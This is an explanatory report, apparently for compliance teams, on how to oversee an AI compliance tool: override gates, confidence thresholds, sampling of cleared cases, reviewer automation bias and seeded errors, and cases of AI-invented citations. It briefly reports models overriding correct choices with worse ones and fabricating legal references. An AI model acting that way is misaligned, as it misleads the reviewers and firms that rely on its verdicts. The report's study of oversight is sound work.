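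Ali used two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, and a second set of tasks about policy choices. On the policy tasks, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones under broad override, which let it change any choice. The gate prevented all of these changes and reduced the share of violations repaired by at most 2.1 percentage points. However, it also blocked improvements to choices that met the requirements but were not the best available. On the project tasks, the models found the best option in such cases more often under broad override than with the gate, by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen and 87.5 for Mistral. As Ali acknowledges, the direction of these effects follows from the rules themselves, so only their size is a finding.

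In a further test, the reviewer could explicitly keep, replace or escalate a choice. Qwen kept all 48 correct choices, but it also kept 19 of the 48 that broke a requirement. Mistral replaced all 48 correct choices, three of them with options that broke a requirement. Neither model escalated any case in 288 reviews.

Requiring a fuller record did not reliably improve the reviews. Ali had the reviewer also copy out the recommended option's score on the secondary goal. Under broad override, Qwen then found the best option in 17 of 288 cases, down from 23, and Mistral in 34, up from 24. But where the original choice broke a requirement, the share of Mistral's final choices that met it fell from 100% to 85.4%. The longer form may have caused much of that fall, because 38 of Mistral's 288 responses no longer had the required format, and an unreadable response left the original choice in place.

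The payment firm could use a gate to protect correct flags. To cancel a flag for a missing signature, a reviewing model would have to point to the second signature, and code would then look for it in the file. But if the gate's code contained only the general €10,000 threshold, the model could still cancel a correct flag on a €6,000 government contract by citing the amount. Ali's tasks did not have this problem because the program always had the complete requirements and the data to check them.

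### Letting the tool abstain

A tool can also decline to give a verdict when its confidence is low and refer the case to a person. The confidence score may come from the model itself, from agreement between repeated runs or from a separate program trained on past errors. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of withholding uncertain answers to Chow's 1970 work on weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the harm of giving none.

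Raising the required confidence reduces errors but sends more cases to reviewers. The table below uses invented numbers for the payment firm's 9,330 clearances and assumes that reviewers spot every breach in the cases they receive.

| Confidence needed to clear | Clearances referred | False clears caught | False clears left | Extra referrals per extra breach caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0 | 0 | 20 | – |
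| 80% | 300 | 7 | 13 | 43 |
| 90% | 930 | 11 | 9 | 158 |
| 95% | 2,300 | 14 | 6 | 457 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 17 | 3 | 900 |

Reviewers catch 7 breaches in the first 300 referrals but only 3 in the last 2,700. Three mistakes that the tool made with high confidence remain undetected even when people read more than half of the clearances.

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) gives a formula for the threshold. If the tool is right with probability p, letting its verdict stand has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an error. This is cheaper than a review when:

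p > 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

If a review costs €20 and a wrong clearance costs €2,000, the tool should clear a request only when it is more than 99% sure. This calculation works only if the tool's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that verdicts with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. In this simple form, it also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026) warns that referral is not guaranteed to improve the result, so it treats human review as part of the system under test.

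The trade-off varies across published results. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), the best method reached 95% accuracy on 62% of the workload and left the rest to people. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports that one method declined 12.3% of questions and reduced wrong answers by 4.2 percentage points, about a third. By a rough estimate, two-thirds of the declined questions would have been answered correctly. *Pinocchio* (2026) sorts answers to financial questions into three levels of confidence, and 27 of the 571 answers in the "reliable" group were wrong.

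The closest example to compliance work is *VERA-8B* (2026), a model that looks for audit risks in the filings of US listed companies. On 310 test filings, it handled 258 automatically and referred 52. It made 5 errors among the 258, all of them false alarms. All 182 of its automatic "no risk" verdicts were correct, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate for such verdicts could still be about 1.6%. The system also did not pass a stricter statistical test for certifying its error rate before deployment.

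A threshold that works on past cases may fail on new ones. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* reports that a simpler method, with its threshold set for 97% accuracy, reached only 94.2% on cases held back for testing, nearly twice the intended error rate. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one set of cases, testing it on another, and not relaxing it after seeing the test errors. If no threshold meets the firm's limits, the tool should not run without review.

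A compliance tool should abstain when required data is missing, as well as when the model's confidence is low. If the contract record is missing, the rest of the file may still look clear, so the model can give a confident verdict without it. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) measures this kind of error in a simulation of 23,000 credit cases. In 15.6% of them, a data source needed for the compliance decision had not responded, so the correct action was to escalate. A pipeline that did not check whether its sources had responded decided 55.1% of those cases anyway. The payment firm can avoid this with a few lines of code that withhold a clearance until the contract system has responded.

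### Sampling the cleared cases

Automatic checks miss some false clears, and the only direct way to find those is for people to read cleared requests. Lawyers use a similar check in large lawsuits, where each side has to hand over its relevant documents and software often sets aside those that look irrelevant. In this check, called an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents set aside. The share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate.

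A low elusion rate can be misleading when relevant documents are rare. The payment firm's rate is only 0.2% (20 out of 9,330), but those 20 documents are a tenth of all its breaches. The firm should compare the estimated number of missed breaches with the number it caught.

Banks use a related test when they monitor for money laundering. Suppose a bank's system raises an alert when a customer deposits more than €9,000 in cash in a week. Analysts also investigate a sample of customers who deposited between €7,000 and €9,000. If they find suspicious activity there, the threshold is probably too high. The test covers deposits where misses are likely, but it cannot find laundering that involves no cash.

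### How large the sample has to be

For the payment firm, each of the 20 false clears has a chance of n ÷ 9,330 of being in a random sample of n clearances. The chance that the sample contains none of them is therefore about:

(1 − n ÷ 9,330)²⁰

The firm would have to read about 1,300 clearances each month, or 14% of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one false clear. If it read only 100, the chance would be 19%.

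Finding one false clear does not show how many there are. A sample of 1,300 would contain about three on average. If reviewers found three, the estimated total would be about 22, but totals from about 6 to 60 would also be reasonably compatible with that result.

Smaller samples can still detect large failures. If the firm checks 300 clearances a month, it has a 48% chance of finding at least one of the usual 20 false clears. If the old threshold returned to the rule store and false clears rose to 120, the chance would be 98%. Samples also add up over time. Checking 110 clearances a month gives the firm a 94% chance of finding at least one false clear within a year, though by then it may have paid many improper requests.

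Sampling by risk finds more breaches for the same effort. Suppose 930 of the cleared requests have a warning sign, such as an amount just under €10,000, a public body among the parties or a confidence score barely above the threshold. These 930 requests contain 12 of the 20 false clears, and the other 8,400 contain 8. The firm reads 400 from each group.

| | Requests with a warning sign | Other requests |
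|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 930 | 8,400 |
| False clears | 12 | 8 |
| In the sample | 400 | 400 |
| False clears expected in the sample | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| Requests that each sampled case represents | 2.3 | 21 |

The 800 requests should contain between five and six false clears, about twice as many as the purely random sample of 1,300. But the firm can no longer estimate the total by multiplying the sample's overall rate by 9,330, which would give about 65 false clears instead of 20. It has to weight each false clear it finds by the number of requests that the sampled request represents, as Nitarach and colleagues did with bank transactions.

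Weighting corrects the average but leaves a lot of uncertainty about the larger group. In about two months out of three, the 400 ordinary requests will contain no false clears, and the estimate for that group will be zero. In the other months, each false clear found adds 21 to the estimate. Finding none in 400 requests rules out only miss rates above about 0.75%, so there could still be 63 false clears among the 8,400. The firm still needs the random part of the sample because its list of warning signs covers only the failures that somebody thought of.

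*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used a low-confidence sample and a random sample to check data that an LLM had extracted from clinical trial protocols. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 items with the lowest confidence, leaving five possible errors, and all 24 items chosen at random from the rest. But finding no errors in 24 items is compatible with an error rate of almost 12%, so the random sample was too small to show that the rest of the data were sound.

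### An audit of German health insurers' websites

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) applied several of these methods in an audit of 56,198 pages from 84 websites of public health insurers and their sub-sites. The audit aimed to find statements that needed medical, legal or editorial review, such as a benefit promised without its conditions.

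The workflow first screened pages with fixed rules, then used a cheaper model to set aside those that seemed less urgent. In all, an LLM reviewed 18,215 pages in depth, and 37,983 did not get this review. The in-depth review produced 35,998 records, each meant to be supported by a quotation. Code then searched the page for the quoted words and found them for 31,347 records, which proves only that the words are on the page. It could not find another 4,631 quotations, and those records need a further check before anyone uses them in public.

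If the law changed after both the page's last update and the model's training, the model might fail to detect that the page was out of date. Möller's workflow therefore also used selected recent changes in law and medicine to trigger a check against the source.

DeepSeek v4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then assessed the same 182 flagged cases. They agreed on 75.8% of them, with a kappa of 0.532. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, one model recommended a check against an outside source and the other rated further review as having little value. Möller queues the disagreements for human review and does not treat agreement as proof that the models are right.

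To test the pages that the workflow had set aside, Möller had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, review 300 of them, mostly from groups likely to contain problems. It flagged a possible issue on 100 pages and rated 42 of them serious. It flagged only one of the 30 sampled pages with generally weak warning signs. Möller therefore warns against applying the overall 33% rate to all 37,983 pages, which would greatly overestimate the number with issues. No person checked the 300 results, so some of the 100 issues may be false alarms, and the model may have missed others.

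The audit shows that staged evidence can work on a large scale, but it does not measure how accurate the results are. The workflow also queued 21,452 records for individual review, which would take one person about 3,600 hours at ten minutes each.

### Watching for drift

A tool's accuracy can drift as its supplier updates the model, the firm changes its rules or the requests change. The firm can detect the effects of a new model or rule by rerunning its fixed set of release tests. Because suppliers may not announce every update, the firm should also run the tests on a schedule, perhaps weekly.

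A newer model can make more citation errors than an older one. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive default models of the free version of ChatGPT. A user would have been switched from each model to the next without changing a setting. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% with the GPT-4o models of mid-2024 but rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1.

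A firm should compare the results case by case, because the overall score can stay the same when individual results change. Suppose the tool now clears six test breaches that it used to flag, and six compliant requests that it used to flag by mistake. Accuracy is unchanged, but there are six more false clears. All twelve changes were also towards clearance. If changes in either direction were equally likely, that would happen only about once in 4,000 times.

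When the firm changes its threshold, someone has to work out the new correct verdict for each affected case in the test set. The firm should also add every false clear it finds in its samples, but keep part of the set unchanged so that it can compare results over several years.

Fixed test cases cannot detect a change in the requests, so the firm should also track its flag rate. Its tool flags 670 of 10,000 documents in a typical month, and that number would vary by about 50 in either direction by chance. If the tool began to miss 20 more breaches a month, false clears would double, but flags would fall only to 650, and nobody would notice a drop that small.

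Breaking the figures down makes some of these changes visible. Suppose the tool normally flags 30 requests between €10,000 and €15,000 each month for a missing signature. If the old threshold returned, those flags would drop to almost none, while the total would fall only to 640. The firm could track flags by amount, country, contract type and rule cited, but with dozens of such series, a few will look unusual every month by chance.

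The override rate, the share of flags that reviewers reject, can also help detect failures. It is normally 73% at the payment firm. A sudden rise might mean that the model has started to misread a rule. A fall to 50% might mean either that the tool has improved or that reviewers have begun to accept its flags without reading the files. To find out which, the firm could have a second person judge a sample of the same requests without seeing the tool's verdict or the first reviewer's decision.

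## Experiments on human reviewers and sign-off

When a reviewer at the payment firm signs off a flagged request, the signature does not show how thoroughly they checked it. The reviewer may have read only the tool's verdict and justification, may also have opened the policy and the payment record, or may have judged the request before looking at the verdict. How much the reviewer did determines which faults the review can reveal.

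| What the reviewer did before signing | A fault the reviewer can find | A fault that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Read the verdict and the justification | The reasons contradict the verdict. | The justification quotes a clause that does not exist. |
| Also opened the cited clause and the payment record | The clause is invented or out of date, or the amount is wrong. | A stricter rule for government contracts applies, and the justification omits it. |
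| Judged the request from the file and the whole policy, then looked at the verdict | The tool overlooked the stricter rule. | The contract record never reached the file. |

The firm should have reviewers record which of these they did. If the form has only the word "reviewed" and a signature line, a manager or regulator may assume the reviewers checked more than they did.

Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish ceremonial review, a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, uncertainty and reasoning. Researchers whose work they surveyed warn repeatedly that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent. Reviewers also need the authority to reject an output and an employer willing to accept the consequences. At the payment firm, that could mean backing a reviewer who holds up a payment the sales department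 wants to make today.

Time logs can reveal the most rushed reviews. If reviewers sign off 670 requests in 20 hours, they average less than two minutes on each, which is hardly enough to read a contract. But spending a long time on a file does not prove that a reviewer read it carefully. To learn which errors reviewers catch, researchers give them cases with known answers and make some of the advice wrong.

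### How wrong advice affects reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes the two kinds of error it produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, such as when a reviewer confirms a false alarm. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, such as when a reviewer overlooks a missing signature in a cleared request.

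*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large the effect can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
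|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of these mammograms right. The figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals that separates the two effects. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, and incorrect advice made accuracy lower than it was without AI.

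Reviewers trained in AI can still be misled by a model's errors. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which physicians could choose to consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% used the model. Those given a version with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower than those given one without. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it reduced the effect of the errors.

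These were medical tasks, and the bias may be weaker in other fields. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and knew little about it. All four studies that found no bias used experts doing work that matched their jobs, and the studies among the nine that gave experts a realistic task found much weaker evidence of bias. Compliance reviewers are also experts on their own task, so they may be less prone to the bias, but the radiologists were experts too and still were not fully protected.

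The effort needed to disagree also affects how many errors people correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A review screen creates the same imbalance if reviewers can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to override.

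Some groups also resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. When the AI gave wrong advice on easy items, the West Point group's odds of following it were about 60% lower, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The groups may have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that military training caused the difference.

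### An experiment close to compliance work

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for a compliance department. In Los Angeles, a company that has bought a debt can ask the court to rule in its favour when the debtor does not respond to its lawsuit. Court staff must first check whether the filings, about 55 pages per case, meet a list of legal requirements. For example, the company must have sued within four years of the last payment and supplied a sworn declaration.

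The researchers built an assistant on gpt-4.1 that marks each requirement "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why. It links the explanation to quotations and tables in the filings, and a program discards any quotation it cannot find in the filings. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 real cases each, with or without the assistant, and had up to 10 minutes per case. The correct answers came from a majority of three trained annotators.

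Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They also found more of the defects overall, but the gain was uneven.

| Requirement | Defects | Found without the assistant | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment proven and within four years | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address proven | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
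| Balance of the debt proven | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of ownership proven | 6 | 50% | 50% |

These percentages imply that students found 67 of the 89 defects without the assistant and 75 with it. Six of the eight additional defects concerned consistency with the complaint. Across the same five requirements, students wrongly rejected about 128 valid items without the assistant and about 70 with it. The assistant therefore improved accuracy mostly by reducing false alarms. A firm that worries mainly about missed defects could expect a smaller benefit, and there was none for the debtor's address.

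The time limit may also have affected the result. When a student ran out of time, the website recorded the remaining requirements as satisfied. Students without the assistant were slower, so some of the defects counted as missed may be ones they never reached.

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On six of the seven requirements they were more accurate than the assistant alone, although these differences were not statistically significant. They also accepted some wrong recommendations on items that students without the assistant had judged correctly, but the benefit from correct recommendations outweighed this loss.

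Worledge and colleagues also checked the court's own decisions on a random sample of 92 requests. Six had defects serious enough to require rejection, but the court had rejected none of the 92. It is therefore not safe to assume that human review without AI is an accurate standard.

There is less evidence on auditors. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two experiments on whether automation weakens auditors' motivation and judgement. Gies College of Business (2026) describes two others on the opposite problem, auditors' reluctance to rely on AI-supported advice. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, false alarms often cause this reluctance. At the payment firm, 73% of flags are false alarms.

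### Why people miss rare breaches

People are more likely to overlook something when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual tasks. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) cites a 2013 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues found that newly trained airport screeners also missed rare targets.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed an average of 51.1% of those images. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

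At 10%, taking a majority vote made the misses worse. If each person independently misses a share m of the targets, the chance that at least two out of three people miss one is:

3m² − 2m³

If three independent reviewers each miss 40% of cases, their majority vote misses about 35%. If each misses 51.1%, the vote misses about 51.7%, because voting amplifies whatever most reviewers do. At that higher rate, sending a case for further review after a single objection would reduce misses to about 13% but cause more false alarms. The real figure would be higher than 13%, since people tend to miss the same difficult images.

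The 51.1% does not apply to compliance work. Students judged each cell from a single image, whereas a compliance reviewer can reread a document and look things up. But breaches are much rarer among the payment firm's cleared requests, at one in 467, than cancerous cells were in the experiment. A reviewer who reads 32 cleared requests a day would come across a breach about every three weeks, and might well stop expecting any.

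### Judging before seeing the verdict

Having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the tool's can limit automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance.

In a newer trial, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and the others answered first and could then revise. Overall, the first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis. On final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

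This does not mean that reviewers should see the verdict first. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so following it usually helped. The trial measured overall scores, not how physicians responded to planted errors, and it was large enough to detect only differences of about 10 points or more.

When the physician answered first, the AI was given that answer and tended to repeat it. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A firm that wants independent verdicts from the reviewer and the tool has to withhold each one's verdict from the other.

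Recording the reviewer's first verdict also lets a firm measure the tool's influence. In this trial, scores on final diagnoses and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8% after the physician saw the AI's analysis. A compliance department could count the same changes in cases where it later establishes the correct verdict.

In a related trial, about 100 law students used Gemini 2.5 Pro either from the start of a task or only as a final editor (Midwest Frontier AI). Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) concludes that AI helps most when lawyers can assess its output independently, and that it may do harm when it replaces careful reasoning. The trial's tasks were more structured than much legal work.

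### Linking claims to their sources

A reviewer can quickly check a justification that links each claim to a passage in the file. Explanations without such links can make people rely on the AI more, even when it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

The Los Angeles results fit this, since the assistant saved the most time on requirements that made students search many pages for one fact. But every student who had the assistant also had the links, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the links from that of the rest of the assistant.

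*Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of format. According to Worledge and colleagues, in a study of 206 law students, AI highlighting of passages in legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither time nor quality. Highlights direct readers to the original text, which they may skip if they have a summary.

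University of Hamburg's *AI in auditing* describes a tool, already used by some auditors, that links each disclosure requirement to the relevant text in a company's management report. Its evidence is a survey of experienced auditors, which can record their opinion of the tool but not how many errors they catch with it.

Links help least with omissions, because a reviewer cannot follow a link to a rule that the tool missed. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) presents a tool that points out missing facts as well as unsupported claims. The payment firm could similarly use a fixed checklist that requires the reviewer to answer "Is this a government contract?" even when the justification doesn't mention one.

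### Showing how certain the tool is

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three LLMs of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

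Because the group received both cues together, the trial does not show which of them worked. Errors were also far more common in the trial than in live use. At the payment firm, nearly every cleared request would correctly get a green light, so a reviewer might soon start skipping files that have one. The three rating models could also make the same mistake as the tool and give a false clear a green light, as the overlap in LLM judges' errors suggests. Before relying on such a display, the firm should count how many known false clears get a green light.

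### Second reviewers and written reasons

A second reviewer adds most when both people judge the case separately and any disagreement goes to a third. To establish their correct answers, Worledge and colleagues had three trained annotators judge every case separately, not just the disputed ones, and took the majority decision. Before the third round, annotators agreed on 88% to 97% of cases for each of the five requirements where defects turned up. If only disagreements had gone to a third person, that person would have judged up to 12% of cases on any one of these requirements. However, not every disagreement reveals an error that both sides can recognise.

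Many organisations instead have a second person countersign after the first. None of the experiments above tested this. The second person sees the tool's verdict and a colleague's approval, so the two reviewers may well miss the same breach. Countersigning also lets each reviewer say that the other checked.

These experiments did not test compulsory written reasons either. The argument for them is that a reviewer who must explain a decision will look for facts to support it. But a reviewer can also paste in the tool's justification, which lengthens the record without any checking. The firm could ask for something the justification does not contain, such as the name of the second manager or the page of the contract that identifies the customer. It should require this for both agreement and overrides, because people correct fewer errors when correcting them takes extra work.

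More evidence supports asking for a probability instead of a yes or no. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 users of a medical labelling platform sorted the same kind of cell images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. When groups of nine gave yes-or-no answers, the majority vote missed about 28% of the cancerous cells. When they gave probabilities and the researchers corrected for the group's tendency to guess too low, the miss rate fell to about 9% and the false alarm rate stayed near 3%.

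That correction needs cases with known answers. When the researchers adjusted only each person's own probabilities, the individual miss rate rose to about 60%, so a firm should test any such adjustment on separate cases before using it.

### Planting known errors

A seeded error is a known mistake planted in the work to test whether a checker finds it. Reviewers can sign off on work without reading it, and seeded errors can show whether this is happening.

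Planted cases can also change how reviewers judge the real ones. A third of the images on the labelling platform had known answers, and users got immediate feedback on those. When 20% of the known images showed cancerous cells, users missed around 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells among the other images. When 50% did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms. The extra examples mainly made them more willing to answer "cancerous". The users were competing for small prizes on an image task, so the size of the effect on compliance staff is unknown.

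Suppose the payment firm's reviewers read 400 cleared requests with a warning sign, of which about 5 are breaches. The firm adds 45 known breaches, which raises the share of breaches from about 1% to 11%. Reviewers find 36 of the planted ones, or 80%, and 4 real ones. The firm can estimate the real total as:

real breaches found ÷ share of planted breaches found = 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5

With only 45 planted cases, the reviewers' true detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 65% to 90%. The estimate also assumes that planted breaches are as hard to find as real ones. An obvious breach, such as a blank signature box, would inflate the estimate. Files that were wrongly cleared in the past make better test cases, with names and dates changed so that nobody recognises them.

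The 45 cases take about 11 hours to read. The firm also has to keep them out of the payment run and mark them in the stored record, or a test case could cause a real improper payment. Reviewers should know that the firm plants errors, but not where.

### How many hours the review takes

At 15 minutes per document, reviewing the 670 flagged requests takes about 168 hours a month, and reviewing all 10,000 documents takes 2,500 hours. The table also uses the earlier assumption that 930 of the clearances carry a warning sign.

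| Documents reviewed | Number | Hours | Breaches among them | Hours per breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 670 | 168 | 180 | 0.9 |
| Cleared, with a warning sign | 930 | 233 | 12 | 19 |
| Cleared, without one | 8,400 | 2,100 | 8 | 263 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,500 | 200 | 12.5 |

If one person can read files for 140 hours a month, reading the flagged requests would take slightly more than one full-time reviewer, and reading every request would take 18. Few firms that buy a tool would also employ 18 people to read everything. But reviewers who read only flagged requests never see a false clear, so their sign-off provides no assurance about the other 9,330 requests.

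A thorough check realistically takes about 15 minutes, since annotators in the Los Angeles study averaged 14.1 minutes per case. Court staff have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements, by the researchers' estimate. At four minutes per document, five people at the payment firm could review all 10,000 documents in a combined 667 hours. Reviewing every document would look better to the board than reading only the flagged ones, but the court that worked at this speed rejected none of the six seriously defective requests.

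An assistant that cut review time by 25.9%, as in the experiment, would reduce the 2,500 hours to about 1,850, which would still require 13 or 14 people. A better plan would be to read the flagged requests and the 930 clearances with a warning sign. This would take 400 hours, or three people, and reviewers would see 192 of the 200 breaches. Reading a random sample of 300 of the remaining clearances, to catch sudden large failures, would add 75 hours.

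### Whether an expert's sign-off should be the last check

The first argument for requiring a responsible expert is that a person can do things the tool cannot, such as phone the second manager, notice that a contract seems to be missing, or refuse to sign. A named reviewer also gives the employee or customer someone to complain to. The experiments give this view some support, since students in Los Angeles caught most of the assistant's mistakes, which would otherwise have gone straight into the decision.

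Supporters also argue that checking is not a new burden. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, responds to the claim that checking AI output can take up the time it saves. It argues that lawyers have always had to verify their work and that critics overrate how reliable people were before. The Los Angeles court's record supports the point about human reliability.

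A reader commenting on the article objects that checking becomes a burden when the output contains hallucinations, especially in legal research. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* cites a study in which leading legal research tools hallucinated more than 17% of the time. At that rate, a lawyer cannot safely skip checking any citation, so the tools save time only if checking is faster than doing the research. Faulty citations in signed court filings also show that lawyers do not always check, even when they have a duty to.

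The strongest criticism comes from *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, in which the law and policy scholar Ben Green (2022) argues that these policies rely on an ability people mostly lack. If overseers cannot reliably catch an algorithm's errors, requiring human oversight makes a faulty tool seem acceptable without making it safer, and lets the agency and the vendor avoid accountability. At the payment firm, the vendor could point to a contract that requires human review and management could point to the reviewer's signature, leaving the blame with a reviewer who had two minutes for the file. Green has also said that overseers work to a tight schedule and "have many cases to review" (quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

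In the preprint of the article, Green (2021) proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with the public's approval. A private firm has no such process, but its board could demand the same evidence before counting the reviewer as a safeguard.

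The newer experiments partly counter Green by showing that people can improve on an AI's output when they have training, a checklist, enough time and links to the evidence. A general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong. But the students had two and a half times as long per case as court staff, and Chaturvedi and colleagues found that independent tests of human oversight have mostly used simulated conditions. The results do not show that oversight works when sign-off is added to reviewers' existing workload.

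Defenders of sign-off could accept most of Green's proposal, since it allows human review where evidence shows that it works. They still disagree with him about how much to trust a reviewer whose work hasn't been tested. The experiments support Green's position on this point, because reviewers' performance varied so much with the task and the design. His objection about blame would apply even to a reviewer who passed such a test. The payment firm could address that objection by recording which manager set the time allowed per file and having that manager sign for the workload, just as the reviewer signs for the verdict.

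## Case reports and ways to limit the spread of an error

In the experiments on reviewers, researchers planted the errors. A case report instead starts from an error that has already caused trouble and traces it back through the people and checks that failed to catch it.

### Consultants' reports with invented references

In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report of more than 200 pages to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the rules and software the government uses to penalise job seekers who miss their obligations, so Deloitte was checking whether a system followed the law.

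The department published the report in July. Chris Rudge, who researches law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a colleague, which did not exist. He found other invented references, and the report contained an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August. In October Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used GPT-4o.

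Deloitte missed the invented references in its internal review, and the department accepted the report with them in it. An outsider caught them because he knew the field well enough to doubt a title. Anyone at Deloitte could have found them by looking up each reference, which takes a few minutes and requires no legal training.

The department said that the corrections left the report's substance and recommendations unchanged. But Rudge noted that, in places, the new version replaced a single invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim had not rested on any particular evidence. In a compliance tool, this would be a justification that someone added after reaching a conclusion, and correcting the citation would not test that conclusion.

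A similar case followed in Canada within weeks. The Independent, a news site in Newfoundland and Labrador, found that a health workforce plan cited research papers that did not exist. Deloitte had written the plan for the provincial government for nearly C$1.6 million, and it stood by these recommendations too.

### Court filings with invented authorities

Courts have produced many more such cases, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every citation. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, which held well over 500 decisions by the end of 2025. It covers only problems that a court addressed, so it leaves out filings whose false citations nobody noticed.

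In the English case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a solicitor failed to catch errors in legal research that his client, the claimant, had done with AI tools. He used the research without checking it, relying on his client for the law in a reversal of their usual roles. Of the 45 authorities put before the court, 18 did not exist. In June 2025 the High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator.

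When people represent themselves, even that check is missing. In the Guernsey case mentioned earlier, *The States of Guernsey v Steven Terrance Ogier* (2026), the Royal Court, according to Mondaq, adopted the English courts' position that all parties, with or without a lawyer, must ensure that the cases they cite are genuine and support the point made. This duty does not give people without a lawyer the skill or database access to fulfil it, so in practice the opponent and the judge remain the main safeguards.

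The damage stayed fairly contained in both kinds of case. A false citation appears in one document, and a reader who doubts it can look it up. An error spreads much further when software applies it to every later case of the same kind.

### Bank of America's reused clearances

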